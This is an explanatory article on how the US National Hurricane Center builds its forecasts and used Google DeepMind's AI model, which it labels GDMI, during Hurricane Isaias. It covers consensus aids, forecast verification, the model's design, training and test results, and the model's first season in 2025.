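# How the National Hurricane Center Used Google DeepMind's Model in Its Hurricane Isaias Forecasts

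## How the National Hurricane Center makes a forecast

Hurricane Isaias struck the Florida Panhandle near Destin on the evening of 9 October 2026 with winds of 105 mph, making it a Category 2 hurricane, the second of five steps on the US hurricane wind scale. Conventional computer models at first predicted a track farther west, toward southeastern Louisiana, while an artificial intelligence (AI) model from Google DeepMind predicted the western Panhandle from the start, as Meszaros (2026) reported in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. On 7 October the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), the government office in Miami that issues the official forecasts, was favoring two forecast aids, one of them from the DeepMind model, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). It is hard to establish how much NHC's forecasters relied on that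 model, because they publish no figure for it.

### The six-hour cycle and the advisory

NHC publishes a new official forecast every six hours while a tropical cyclone (a term that includes tropical depressions, tropical storms and hurricanes) is active. The forecast mainly covers the storm's track, which is the path of its center, and its intensity, which is its maximum sustained wind, averaged over one minute. The forecaster predicts both for eight points in time between 12 and 120 hours ahead.

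Each forecast cycle begins at 0000, 0600, 1200 or 1800 UTC and ends three hours later, when NHC publishes the forecast. For example, NHC publishes the forecast from the 8 a.m. Eastern Daylight Time cycle at 11 a.m. NHC measures lead times from the start of the cycle, a convention that its *Forecast Verification* page dates to 1967, so a "12-hour forecast" is for a time only nine hours after publication. NHC also holds coordination calls about particular advisories with local National Weather Service offices, under the rules in the agency's *NWSI 10-602* (2025).

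The products of one cycle go out together under one number as an advisory. NHC's *NHC Tropical Cyclone Text Product Descriptions* sets out what each contains:

- The public advisory, for a general audience, gives the storm's position, winds, motion and pressure, the coastal watches and warnings in force, a plain account of the expected track and intensity, and the hazards on land.
- The forecast/advisory gives the forecast as numbers in a fixed format that software can read, including how far winds of certain strengths reach from the center.
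- The forecast discussion gives the forecaster's reasoning.
- The wind speed probabilities give the chance of winds above three thresholds at particular places.

When watches or warnings are in effect, NHC adds intermediate public advisories every three hours. It can also issue a special advisory at any time if the storm or the warnings change significantly.

In each forecast discussion, one of NHC's hurricane specialists explains the forecast and describes the models behind it, then signs it. This makes the discussion the document to consult on how NHC used a model. On 24 August 2026, for instance, a forecaster named Adams wrote in *Tropical Storm Iselle Discussion Number 4* (2026), about a storm in the eastern Pacific, that the new track lay "near the middle of the track guidance envelope" (the band that the various models' tracks cover) and closest to two aids, HCCA and GDMI. Adams rated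 confidence in the track slightly below average, because the models diverged late in the forecast period, and set the predicted winds near the upper end of the models' range.

A forecast discussion is only a few paragraphs long, and the forecaster chooses which aids to mention. The forecaster may still have looked at a model that the discussion leaves out.

### What the forecaster has to work with

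Forecasters call all the model output they consult "guidance" and each individual item an "aid." Traditional guidance comes from physics-based models, which divide the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and solve the equations of motion in short time steps. The best known are the US Global Forecast System (GFS) and the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). *NHC Track and Intensity Models*, updated in June 2026, lists their grid spacing as roughly 13 and 9 km, respectively. Regional hurricane models use a much finer grid around the storm, with a spacing of about 2 km. The most complex of these models take hours to run on a supercomputer.

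An AI model learns from past weather instead of solving the equations. In training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model reproduces, as closely as it can, how the weather developed in a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of decades of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. The DeepMind model also learned from an archive of past storms. Training takes a lot of computing, but producing a forecast takes very little. In *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*, DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues (2024) ran FourCastNet, an early AI model, on a server with a single graphics processor and produced a ten-day global forecast in about a minute.

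Either kind of model can produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly, usually because each starts from a slightly different state of the atmosphere. The US global ensemble has 31 members and the ECMWF's has 50. The spread of the members indicates how uncertain the forecast is, and their average, the ensemble mean, is often a better single forecast than most of the members. But the mean can also mislead. If half the members forecast landfall in Louisiana and half in Florida, the mean track would run between them, to a stretch of coast where no member forecast landfall. NHC derives the aid it labels GDMI from the mean of 50 DeepMind forecasts.

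### Late models and the last letter of GDMI

A model run that starts from the weather at 1200 UTC is of no use to the 1200 UTC forecast if it finishes too late. The GFS run of that hour finishes at about 1600 UTC, an hour after NHC has published. NHC calls such a model late, and most of the important ones are. The forecaster works with an "early" version instead, which NHC makes from the previous run. DeMaria and colleagues' 2024 paper gives the steps:

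1. Take the track and intensity from the 0600 UTC run, fill them in at three-hour intervals and smooth them.
2. Compare the position and wind that this run predicted for 1200 UTC with the storm's actual position and wind at 1200 UTC.
3. Shift the rest of the forecast by the difference. If the old run had the center 15 nautical miles too far west at 1200 UTC, the whole track moves 15 nautical miles east. (A nautical mile is 1.852 km.)
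4. Renumber the hours, so that the old run's 30-hour forecast becomes the new 24-hour forecast.

For some models, the correction to the wind shrinks to zero at longer lead times. If the 0600 UTC run is missing, NHC can adjust the 0000 UTC run in the same way, but it doesn't use runs more than 12 hours old.

For historical reasons, NHC calls the results interpolated models, which is what the final I in GDMI stands for. NHC's list pairs GDMN with GDMI in the same way that it pairs the late GFS (GFSO) with the interpolated GFS (GFSI).

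DeMaria and colleagues explain that although an AI model runs in minutes, its forecast is late because it has to wait for a physics-based forecasting system to supply a starting picture of the atmosphere. The GDMI track on a forecaster's screen therefore normally comes from a run that began with the weather six hours before the start of the cycle. Shifting the old forecast to match the storm's updated position and strength corrects the starting point, but it cannot correct a wrong turn that the old run makes two days later, and it adds no other newer observations.

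### Consensus aids

Over the years, NHC's most reliable aids have mostly been combinations of several models, which forecasters call consensus aids. The simplest ones average the models' forecasts. When one model's track is too far left and another's is too far right, the average can be closer than either.

How much this helps depends on how independent the errors are. Suppose that *n* models have no consistent bias and a typical error of size *s*, and that the correlation between any two models' errors is *r*. The typical error of their average is then

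*s* × √[(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*]

In a hypothetical consensus of four models, each with a typical error of 60 nautical miles, the average is off by about 30 miles if the errors are unrelated and about 47 if their correlation is one half. If all four models always make the same mistake, averaging doesn't reduce the error. A mediocre model can therefore improve a consensus if its errors differ enough from those of the other models. AI models looked promising early on for this reason, because they work so differently from physics-based ones. When DeMaria and colleagues added four AI models to a consensus of physics-based ones for storms of 2023, the five-day track error fell by 11%, and even the weakest of the four helped when added alone. Newer models have since overtaken those four, but combining models with independent errors still helps.

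The main simple consensus for Atlantic tracks is TVCA, which has six members in NHC's June 2026 list, including GDMI. When all six are available, each has a weight of one sixth, so if GDMI moved 60 nautical miles east and the others stayed put, TVCA would move 10. A forecaster who follows TVCA is therefore partly following the DeepMind model. Membership varies from one cycle to the next because TVCA needs only two members to run. *Predicting Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Errors using a Probabilistic Neural Network* (2025), which estimates the likely error of NHC's forecasts, uses the number of available models as an input because errors may grow when a good model is missing.

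### How HCCA learns its weights

The second aid that NHC favored for Isaias, the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA), gives its member models unequal weights. HFIP is the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program, a federal research effort. NHC introduced HCCA before the 2015 season, and *An evaluation of the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA)* (Simon and Penny, 2017) notes that it resembles an older "superensemble" from Florida State University. Hurricane specialist Michael Lowry writes in Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) that human forecasters rely most on corrected consensus models.

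The procedure begins with a training set of past forecasts from each input model, alongside what the storms actually did. DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues (2022), in *The National Hurricane Center Tropical Cyclone Model Guidance Suite*, say that the set covers the previous few hurricane seasons. Multiple linear regression, a standard statistical method, then finds the weights that would have brought the combined forecast closest to the truth over that set, and HCCA applies those weights to the models' new forecasts. In its general form, a bias-correcting regression of this kind looks like this:

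forecast = *O* + *w*₁(*F*₁ − *M*₁) + *w*₂(*F*₂ − *M*₂) + … + *w*ₙ(*F*ₙ − *M*ₙ)

Here *O* is the average observed value in the training cases, *M*₁ is model 1's average prediction for those cases, *F*₁ is its current forecast and *w*₁ is its weight. The regression finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors over the training cases.

A small example with invented numbers shows what this does. Take two models, A and B, and only one quantity, how far east a storm will move in 48 hours. In the training cases storms moved 100 nautical miles east on average. Model A predicted 80 on average, so it has a westward bias of 20, and model B predicted 110, an eastward bias of 10. The regression has given A a weight of 0.3 and B, whose forecasts followed the real storms more closely, a weight of 0.6. Today A predicts 60 and B predicts 160:

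forecast = 100 + 0.3 × (60 − 80) + 0.6 × (160 − 110) = 100 − 6 + 30 = 124

A plain average of the two would be 110. Removing each model's bias first would raise that to 115, and the unequal weights account for the rest of the difference. The weights in the example add up to 0.9 rather than 1, which moves the result slightly back toward how past storms typically behaved.

In June 2026, NHC listed eleven inputs to HCCA for track and intensity together. The list did not include the DeepMind model (GDMI), although CIRA, a research institute that works with NHC, had reported in April in *New Publication* (2026) that work to add it was under way. Simon, Penny and colleagues (2018) examined track forecasts from 2015 in *A Description of the Real-Time HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA)*. In those forecasts, HCCA gave the largest weights to the main ECMWF model and the mean of the US ensemble.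 HCCA was the most skillful model for Atlantic tracks that year out to 48 hours.

*The Hurricane Track Fit Consensus Model for Improving Hurricane Forecasting* (2022) describes a later method in the same style. It fits a separate regression for every forecast hour, because a model's bias can differ between one day ahead and three days ahead. For Atlantic storms from 2014 to 2021, its track errors were about 8% smaller than the official forecasts' errors at both 24 and 72 hours. The test was retrospective, so this figure probably overstates the improvement somewhat.

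The weakness of learned weights is that they are based on past performance. A model that has just improved keeps its old weight, and the combination can do badly on a storm unlike those in the training set. Simon and Penny found that HCCA did well over a season, but that how it compared with a plain average could change from one forecast to the next.

### The weight a forecaster gives

None of these aids is the official forecast. NHC says the official forecast is based on all the available guidance and the forecaster's experience, and NOAA's older *Technical Summary of the National Hurricane Center Track and Intensity Models* adds that a forecast never relies solely on one model. When forecasters write that they are leaning on GDMI or giving it more weight, they are describing a judgement. They don't calculate a numerical weight for GDMI or HCCA, whereas the weights within HCCA come from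 a regression.

The map alone doesn't show how much weight the forecaster gave GDMI. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that GDMI now crosses the coast 60 nautical miles east of where the last official track did, and that the new official track crosses 20 nautical miles east of that point. The forecaster may have given GDMI a third of the weight and the old position the rest. Equally, the forecaster may have trusted GDMI almost completely but moved the track in stages, in case the next run swung back. Steadiness is valuable in itself because people plan around the forecast, and *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) scores forecasts on how much they change from cycle to cycle as well as on their error. Or the forecaster may have followed another aid that happened to lie 20 nautical miles east. The wording of the discussion is the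 best evidence for telling these three cases apart.

### Measuring how good a forecast was

After each season, NHC verifies its forecasts by comparing them with the "best track", its reconstruction of each storm's position and strength at six-hour intervals. The reconstruction uses all the data available after the storm. Scores published within days of a storm use provisional positions, so they can change slightly when the final best track is released. The best track is smoothed, so a hurricane's eye may have been 5 or 10 miles from it at a given moment.

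Track error is the distance over the Earth's surface between the forecast position and the best-track position at the same time. Forecasters often split it into an along-track part, which lies in the direction of the storm's motion and shows whether the forecast was too fast or too slow, and a cross-track part, which lies at right angles and shows whether it was too far left or right. If a storm is moving due north and the forecast put its center 26 nautical miles too far west and 12 too far south, the cross-track error is 26 to the left, the along-track error is 12 on the slow side, and the track error is √(26² + 12²), or about 29. For a storm that meets a coast head-on, a cross-track error means the forecast was wrong about which towns would be hit hardest, and an along-track error means it was wrong about when. If one forecast takes a northbound storm to Louisiana and another takes it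 to the Florida Panhandle, the difference between them is almost entirely cross-track.

Intensity error is the absolute difference between the forecast wind speed and the best-track wind speed. Averaging the signed differences gives the bias, which shows whether a model tends to underestimate or overestimate storms' strength.

Some storms are much easier to forecast than others, so a small error is not always an achievement. Skill allows for this by comparing the error with that of a deliberately naive forecast:

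skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

If a forecast misses by 45 nautical miles and the baseline misses by 150, the forecast has a skill of 70%. A forecast that only matches the baseline has zero skill, and a worse one has negative skill. For track, the baseline is CLIPER5, a statistical model that uses the storm's position, recent motion and wind, and the time of year, but no information about the surrounding atmosphere. NHC forecasters Zelinsky and Pasch (2023) say in their training slides, *Tropical Cyclone Track Prediction*, that CLIPER5 is no longer useful as guidance but remains a benchmark. For intensity, the baseline is Decay-SHIFOR5, which accounts for weakening over land.

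Skill is a better guide to a season than to a single storm. For 1990 to 2009, CLIPER5's errors accounted for 67% of the year-to-year variation in NHC's average track error at 24 hours, but only 23% at 120 hours, and Cangialosi and colleagues warn that the baselines are probably less useful for small samples. A single hurricane also provides fewer independent tests than it has advisories. Forecasts made six hours apart share most of their information and tend to have similar errors, so DeMaria and colleagues treat forecasts less than 18 hours apart as related when they test whether one model really beat another. NHC makes about 16 forecasts for a storm it tracks for four days, but only five or six of them count as independent under that rule.

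## How the DeepMind model predicts a hurricane

NHC's GDMI aid comes from WeatherNext Cyclones, an AI model that predicts global weather and the position, strength and size of every tropical cyclone. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) described the model in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, published in *Nature* on 6 August 2026, two months before Isaias. The model generates its ensemble with a technique from an earlier paper on general weather forecasting, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, by Alet, Price and colleagues (2025).

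### The starting picture of the atmosphere

The model starts each run from two snapshots of the atmosphere, six hours apart. Each snapshot is an estimate, called an analysis, that ECMWF produces by blending a short physics-based forecast with recent observations, a process known as data assimilation. The snapshots include temperature, humidity, wind and other quantities at 13 levels, and several quantities at the surface. In all, the model works with 84 values at each of about a million grid points, spaced 0.25 degrees (about 28 km) apart.

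The hurricane appears in the model's input only as a pattern of pressure and wind in the analysis, without NHC's own estimate of the storm's position or strength. The storm in the analysis is usually weaker than the real one, because a 28 km grid is too coarse to capture the narrow ring of strongest winds around the eye.

Data assimilation also determines when the forecasts are ready. ECMWF uses observations from a few hours before and after the analysis time, then takes a few more hours to compute the analysis. The DeepMind forecasts therefore arrive about 6.5 hours after their start time, although the network takes just under a minute to produce a 15-day forecast on one of Google's AI chips. The 0600 UTC run is ready at about 1230 UTC, in time for NHC's 1200 UTC forecast.

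### One six-hour step, repeated

The neural network uses the two snapshots to predict the atmosphere six hours later. It first transfers the values from the grid to a mesh of about 41,000 points spread evenly over the globe. Then 24 layers of calculation pass information between neighboring parts of the mesh, and a final stage transfers the result back to the grid. The network's calculations use about 180 million adjustable numbers, called parameters.

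The prediction then becomes the newer of the two snapshots, the oldest one drops out, and the network runs again:

*X*ₜ = *f*(*X*ₜ₋₁, *X*ₜ₋₂; *θ*ₜ)

Here *X*ₜ is the atmosphere at step *t*, *f* is the network and *θ*ₜ is the set of parameters for that step. A five-day forecast takes 20 steps, and a forecast to the model's limit of 15 days takes 60. Errors accumulate from step to step. If the winds that steer a hurricane are slightly wrong after one day, every later step starts from the wrong winds.

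### Why the members differ

Unlike the members of many physics-based ensembles, the DeepMind members all start from the same analysis. They differ because the network itself varies a little from member to member and from step to step:

*θ*ₜ = *θ*\* + Δ · *ε*ₜ

The trained parameters are *θ*\*, and *ε*ₜ is a list of 32 random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The matrix Δ, which training also adjusts, turns those 32 numbers into small changes to the parameters. A new list is drawn for each member at every step.

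The same 32 numbers affect the whole globe, so one random draw of them can shift a ridge of high pressure and the storm beside it together. Separate noise at every grid point would tend to produce speckle. Alet and colleagues call the technique a functional generative network in their 2025 paper. It is fast because it runs the network once per step, whereas GenCast, Google DeepMind's previous ensemble model, ran its network 40 times to remove noise from a random starting field.

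Google also trained four separate networks from different random starting points and divides the members among them. In the 2025 paper's tests, each network produced 14 of the 56 members. The four networks can produce different forecasts where the past data left some behavior of the atmosphere uncertain, which adds to the spread.

### From maps to a storm track

Earlier AI weather models predicted only the atmosphere, and a separate program then searched the result for storms. The program could find a center fairly well, but the wind speed that it read off was far too low for a strong hurricane because the grid's winds were too low. WeatherNext Cyclones has 16 extra output maps that address this. One shows how likely it is that a cyclone's center is nearby. The others give the storm's maximum wind, its central pressure, the distance from the center to the strongest winds, and how far winds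 of 34, 50 and 64 knots reach in each of four directions. (A knot is 1.15 mph.)

To teach the network to draw the first map, the researchers turned each past storm position into a smooth bump:

*E* = exp(−*d*² / 2ℓ²), with ℓ = 120 km

*E* is 1 at the storm's center and falls with the distance *d* from it, to 0.61 at 120 km and 0.14 at 240 km. This gradual decrease is easier to learn from than a single marked point, because a prediction 50 km off still overlaps with the right answer. For the other maps, the researchers wrote the storm's recorded value, such as a wind of 90 knots, into every grid point within 120 km of the center and left the rest of the globe blank. The network can therefore predict a wind of 120 knots for a storm even if no grid point in its simulated atmosphere has winds that strong.

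A short tracking program then turns the maps into a track, one six-hour step at a time:

1. Start from the storm's known center and, once there are two positions, extend the line between them to get a first guess for the next one.
2. Find the highest point of the probability map within 250 km of the guess.
3. Average the positions within 250 km of that high point, weighted by probability. This gives the new center, which can lie between grid points.
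4. Read the wind speed, pressure and size from the other maps at that center.
5. End the track if the probability around the center has nearly vanished.

The ensemble mean is the average of the members' forecasts. Alet and colleagues drop a storm from the mean once fewer than 30% of the members still include it.

The model feeds only the predicted atmospheric conditions back into the network for the next step. If the map shows winds of 100 knots after two days, the network calculates the next wind speed from the large-scale weather, without using that figure.

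### Training data and objective

The network learned general weather from ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, for 1979 to 2018. It then learned from ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 onward, which have the same form as the data it receives in real use. The storm records come from IBTrACS, an international archive of best tracks, and cover nearly 5,000 cyclones over 45 years. The weather data take up about 20 terabytes and the storm records about 10 megabytes.

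Training began with 500,000 rounds of adjustment on a coarse 1-degree grid and moved to the 0.25-degree grid for the last 75,000. Training used the storm maps only in the final 43,000 rounds. In the last stage, the network forecast up to eight steps in a row, or 48 hours ahead, and the training program scored every step so that the network learned to work from its own imperfect output. Each of the four networks took about four days to train.

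The score that training minimizes is the fair continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For *N* forecasts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ of a quantity whose true value is *y*, it is

fCRPS = (1/*N*) Σᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *y*| − [1 / (2*N*(*N* − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ|

The first part penalizes distance from the truth and the second rewards the forecasts for differing from each other. In training, the network makes just two forecasts at a time, and the formula becomes

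fCRPS = ½|*x*₁ − *y*| + ½|*x*₂ − *y*| − ½|*x*₁ − *x*₂|

Suppose a storm's wind turned out to be 100 knots. Forecasts of 80 and 90 knots score 10 + 5 − 5 = 10. Forecasts of 90 and 110 score 5 + 5 − 10 = 0, the best possible score, because they lie on either side of the actual speed. Scattering the forecasts too widely would worsen the average score, because the two are independent random draws. They often fall on the same side of the actual speed, and a wide scatter then puts them far from it. Over many cases, a network gets the lowest average score when the spread of its forecasts matches the real uncertainty. A network trained on squared error alone would do best by always predicting the average outcome.

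The training program takes a weighted average of this score over all places and variables. A storm's existence, maximum wind and central pressure have a weight of 10, compared with 1 for most of the upper-air variables. The wind and pressure maps count only within 120 km of a real storm.

This objective scores each place and each variable separately, so a network could in principle get the odds right at every point and still produce members that make no sense as whole weather maps. A referee raised this concern in Nature's *Peer Review File* and asked for evidence that the patterns were realistic and stayed stable in long runs. Alet and colleagues answered that 32 numbers shared across the globe leave little room for incoherent patterns. After the revision, the same referee considered the concerns mostly addressed.

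### Which version fed GDMI in October 2026

Google has used several similar names for its weather models:

- **The June 2025 model.** Google DeepMind (2025) launched the Weather Lab site on 12 June 2025 with an experimental cyclone model that produced 50 scenarios. It was publicly known as FNV3. Hugging Face's *WeatherNext Cyclones*, a page for an outside adaptation of the released model, identifies FNV3 with WeatherNext Cyclones and GDMI with NHC's processed version of it.
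- **WeatherNext Cyclones.** This is the name in the *Nature* paper, which reports that the model had run live since June 2025, with its forecasts going to NHC.
- **WeatherNext 2.** This later update went into operation in October 2025, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). It has the same design but separate training, and also predicts winds 100 meters above the ground. Some of the confusion comes from Google itself, whose *Our WeatherNext 2 AI model demonstrated a massive leap forward* (2026) used this name when announcing the *Nature* results.
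- **WeatherNext 3.** Google announced it on 3 September 2026 in *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model*. It produces hourly forecasts, has a finer grid of 0.1 degrees at the surface and takes in satellite data directly.

GDMI was almost certainly WeatherNext Cyclones when Isaias struck, although the National Hurricane Center's model table gives no version name. As of 22 October, the table described GDMI as the mean of 50 members on a 28 km grid, trained on ERA5 and IBTrACS and then on ECMWF's operational analyses. That matches WeatherNext Cyclones but not WeatherNext 3. WeatherNext 3 is the version most likely to be confused with GDMI because Weather Lab was displaying storm tracks from an experimental 64-member WeatherNext 3 ensemble on 10 September, a month before landfall, as Michael Lowry's newsletter post *The AI Model that Continues to Blow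 Away the Competition* (2026) shows. The table alone can't rule out WeatherNext 2, but Google's guide to Weather Lab lists WeatherNext 2 and 3 as sources of general weather maps and WeatherNext Cyclones as the source of cyclone tracks.

By 22 October, the same table listed GDMI as an input to HCCA, which it had not done in June. If NHC added GDMI before 7 October, HCCA was partly based on GDMI when forecasters favored the two aids for Isaias, so agreement between them was weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts.

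On the day the *Nature* paper appeared, Google released the code and trained weights of WeatherNext Cyclones and WeatherNext 2 under licenses that let anyone use and adapt them. The release includes three sets of weights for WeatherNext Cyclones, trained on data through 2022, 2023 and 2024, so outsiders can test the model on storms it wasn't trained on. The release doesn't show whether the version running in October 2026 was also trained on storms from 2025.

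### Results on the storms of 2023 and 2024

Alet and colleagues chose the model's design using data from 2022, then tested that design, unchanged, on cyclones around the world in 2023 and 2024. For each test year, they retrained the model on data through the end of the previous year. They compared models only on cases where every model had a forecast. They also tested the forecasts in interpolated form, as NHC's forecasters receive them.

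For track, the main comparison was with ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Five days ahead, the average error of the DeepMind ensemble mean was 230 km (124 nautical miles), compared with 370 km (200 nautical miles) for the ENS mean and 335 km for GenCast. The DeepMind forecast for five days ahead was about as accurate as the ENS forecast for 3.75 days ahead. This 30-hour difference is the basis for the claim that the model gains a day or more. The claim is about average accuracy, so it doesn't mean that NHC can issue every warning a day earlier.

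NHC's forecasters also used consensus aids, so comparing the DeepMind model with those is more relevant than comparing it with ENS alone. By itself, the model clearly beat TVCN, the simple track consensus whose Atlantic version is TVCA. Alet and colleagues also combined the two, using the weights that would have worked best in 2022, and this reduced the track error by an average of 28% compared with TVCN alone. The DeepMind model received 75% of the weight for latitude and 89% for longitude.

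Those weights are far larger than the one sixth that GDMI has in TVCA. If GDMI had a weight of 89%, a shift of 60 nautical miles in its forecast would move the combined forecast by 53 nautical miles, compared with 10 in TVCA. But the optimized weights come from a single year of storms, and the researchers kept them the same at all lead times because they saw signs of overfitting.

The DeepMind mean had smaller intensity errors than HAFS, the US government's high-resolution hurricane model, at every lead time. The difference was statistically significant from half a day to 3.25 days, and it was 3.75 knots at three days. The DeepMind model was more accurate than IVCN, NHC's simple intensity consensus, at short lead times but less accurate at long ones. Combining the two reduced IVCN's error by only 6% on average. Physics-based and statistical models therefore still have a lot to add to intensity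 forecasts.

The ensemble did especially well at predicting rapid intensification, a rise in maximum sustained winds of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Alet and colleagues scored it with the critical success index, which divides the number of correct warnings by the total number of correct warnings, false alarms and missed events. The ensemble's best score was 0.5, compared with just under 0.3 for the leading operational models.

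This is surprising for a model with a 28 km grid, because meteorologists had thought that intensity forecasts needed much finer detail. Google DeepMind calls the reason an open research question. The model's weather maps also seem to contain some information that is missing from its storm outputs. Wang and Chen (2026), in *TC-Next*, applied their own AI method to those maps for the 2025 western Pacific season and got smaller average intensity errors than the model's own tracker did at lead times of 6 to 24 hours.

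Wallace Hogsett, NHC's science and operations officer, says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that NHC partnered directly with Google DeepMind to develop the model. Hogsett and three NHC colleagues, Zelinsky, Cangialosi and Martinez, are among the *Nature* paper's authors. Under the partnership, Google supplies the forecasts and runs Weather Lab, while NOAA supplies data and regularly evaluates new versions of the model, according to WDRB, a Kentucky television station. Because of this collaboration, the people who tested the model knew what forecasters need, but the paper is not an independent evaluation.

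In the peer review file, one referee had separately tested Weather Lab's live forecasts and found them better than existing models at estimating the probabilities of different intensities and of rapid intensification. But the referee thought the manuscript contained little evidence for forecasts beyond five days, although it presented the model as forecasting 15 days ahead. The referee was also concerned that scoring only the cases where all the models had a forecast favors a model that rarely predicts storms and misses many of them. This second concern mattered less once Isaias had formed, because forecasters then needed to know where it would go.

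### Dependence on the European analysis

The model is fast, but it still depends on physics-based forecasting. It can't start without an analysis, and making one requires a physics-based model, a global network of observations and hours of computing. Nearly all of the weather data it learned from also came from ECMWF.

This has three consequences for a forecaster. First, a new observation, such as a pressure reading from an aircraft in the storm, affects a run only if ECMWF has already used it in the analysis. Second, the forecast can inherit the analysis's biases, a weakness of AI models that *WeatherNext 3* was designed to reduce by adding recent satellite data. Third, all 50 members start from the same analysis, so if it has a steering current in the wrong place, every member begins with that mistake. The network was trained to produce random variation that covers the typical effects of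 such errors, and over many storms the spread of the tracks matched the size of the errors well. On a given day, though, the members can agree closely and all be wrong in the same direction.

The shared analysis also limits GDMI's usefulness as an independent check on ECMWF's own forecast. Alet and colleagues found that the DeepMind model's errors were about as correlated with those of physics-based models as those models' errors were with each other, and often less so. The correlation is low enough to make the model valuable in a consensus, but the errors are not independent.

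### What the ensemble mean leaves out

GDMI gives forecasters one track and one wind speed for each forecast time. It averages the predictions of 50 ensemble members, so it doesn't show the most extreme tracks and wind speeds among them.

This is clearest for intensity. Suppose half the members predict that a hurricane will peak at 120 knots after 48 hours and weaken to 90 by 60 hours, while the other half predict 90 knots at 48 hours and 120 at 60 hours. The mean is 105 knots at both times, even though every member reaches 120. Near a coast, the mean can also combine members that are still strengthening over warm water with members that have already made landfall and begun to weaken. If 10 of the 50 members intensify rapidly to 130 knots while the other 40 stay at 80, the mean is 90, which doesn't show the one-in-five chance of a major hurricane.

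The track errors of 230 km and the comparison with HAFS in the *Nature* paper are for the ensemble mean, so they are relevant to GDMI. The paper's results for rapid intensification aren't relevant to it, because Alet and colleagues obtained them by counting how many ensemble members intensified rapidly. A forecaster has to look at the individual members to benefit from that skill.

In 2026, Google began running 1,000 ensemble members for each cyclone to better estimate the chance of rare outcomes. Alet and colleagues found that 1,000 members seven days ahead were more useful than 50 members five days ahead to someone whose preparations would cost a thousandth of the loss they might prevent. Such a person should prepare even when the chance of hurricane-force winds is small. More members don't remove the difficulty of predicting how strong a rapidly intensifying storm will become, however.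 ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* compared leading AI forecasts with official ones and found that all of them still underestimated the peak of some of these storms.

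## June to November 2025: the model joins NHC's guidance

### An experimental model on forecasters' screens

Google opened Weather Lab to the public on 12 June 2025, less than two weeks into the Atlantic hurricane season. NHC's forecasters were already seeing the model's live predictions alongside those of physics-based models, according to Google DeepMind's *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025). Google called the model experimental and the site a research tool, and told visitors to rely on their national weather service for official forecasts and warnings.

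The evidence for the model came from tests on past storms. CIRA found that it had "comparable or greater skill than the best operational models for track and intensity." NHC ran it on storms from 2022 to 2024 with similarly good results, according to Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025). Google's engineers had worked closely with both institutions on the model, as Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025) reports, so neither evaluator was a complete outsider.

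NOAA, NHC's parent agency, then announced a cooperative research and development agreement with Google. MeriTalk's *NOAA, Google Team Up to Tackle Hurricanes With AI* gives the date as 2 July. Google was to supply forecasts in near-real time, NOAA was to evaluate them, and both were to share the results publicly. The work involved NHC's Technology and Science Branch and its Hurricane Specialist Unit, whose members write the official forecasts. NOAA said the partnership would put new models "in the hands of the NHC forecasters" and named integration into its systems as one purpose. It set no date for operational use and made no promise about how much weight the model would get.

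Wallace Hogsett, then NHC's science and operations officer, said in the National Weather Service interview that NHC and its partners tested the AI tools before using any of them for operational decisions. He said NHC began to use them as guidance during the season as forecasters gained experience.

The GDMI aid became available a little later than the website. On 26 June, News4JAX's *National Hurricane Center teams up with Google AI to improve hurricane forecasts* (2025) showed Google's predicted positions for Tropical Storm Andrea, the first Atlantic storm of the year, just north of NHC's official track. But Cangialosi and colleagues had to leave the first two Atlantic storms and the first five eastern Pacific storms out of their 2025 model comparison because GDMI was not yet available, so it probably entered NHC's guidance around the beginning of July. Some AI models didn't reliably reach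 forecasters on time that year, but GDMI met their report's requirement that a model be available for at least two-thirds of the forecasts.

### Hurricane Erin

The model's first prominent test was Hurricane Erin in August. Erin became a hurricane on 15 August and reached Category 5 a day later, with winds of 160 mph, according to CIRA's *Hurricane Erin*. In *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, senior hurricane specialist Brad Reinhart says its winds increased by as much as 75 knots in 24 hours. The storm then turned north and stayed off the US East Coast.

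James Franklin, a former branch chief at NHC, compared the forecasts soon afterward. GDMI had the smallest average errors for both track and intensity through 72 hours, ahead of the official forecast, HCCA and the physics-based models. At four and five days, only HAFS did better. The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review* also rated the DeepMind model highly but did not rank it alone in first place. It named HAFS, the DeepMind model and HCCA as the best for track, and the consensus aids, another regional hurricane model and the DeepMind model as the best for intensity.

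The model's results at longer lead times deserved more attention. Nolan (2025), in *Weather forecasting is getting harder. DeepMind's AI just passed a real test*, pointed out that evacuation orders and other preparations depend mostly on forecasts three to five days ahead, but the model had done best at three days or less.

Michael Lowry, Local 10's hurricane specialist, raised a more basic objection, that a low average error can hide large misses in the forecasts that matter most. The DeepMind model missed the timing of Erin's turn out to sea. HCCA predicted the turn much better, although its average error was larger. In an invented example, one aid misses by 30 nautical miles in eight forecasts and by 90 in the two that matter most, around the turn, while another misses by 50 in all ten. The first has the lower average error, 42 nautical miles against 50, but the second would have been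 more useful to people on the coast.

Lowry suspected that the model had learned to minimize the straight-line distance between forecast and storm, even if that made the timing less accurate. That explanation doesn't fit the training method in the *Nature* paper, which scores maps of storm probability and rewards forecasts for differing from each other. Averaging the ensemble's members may be a better explanation. If some members turn a storm north on Tuesday and others on Wednesday, their mean turns gradually somewhere in between.

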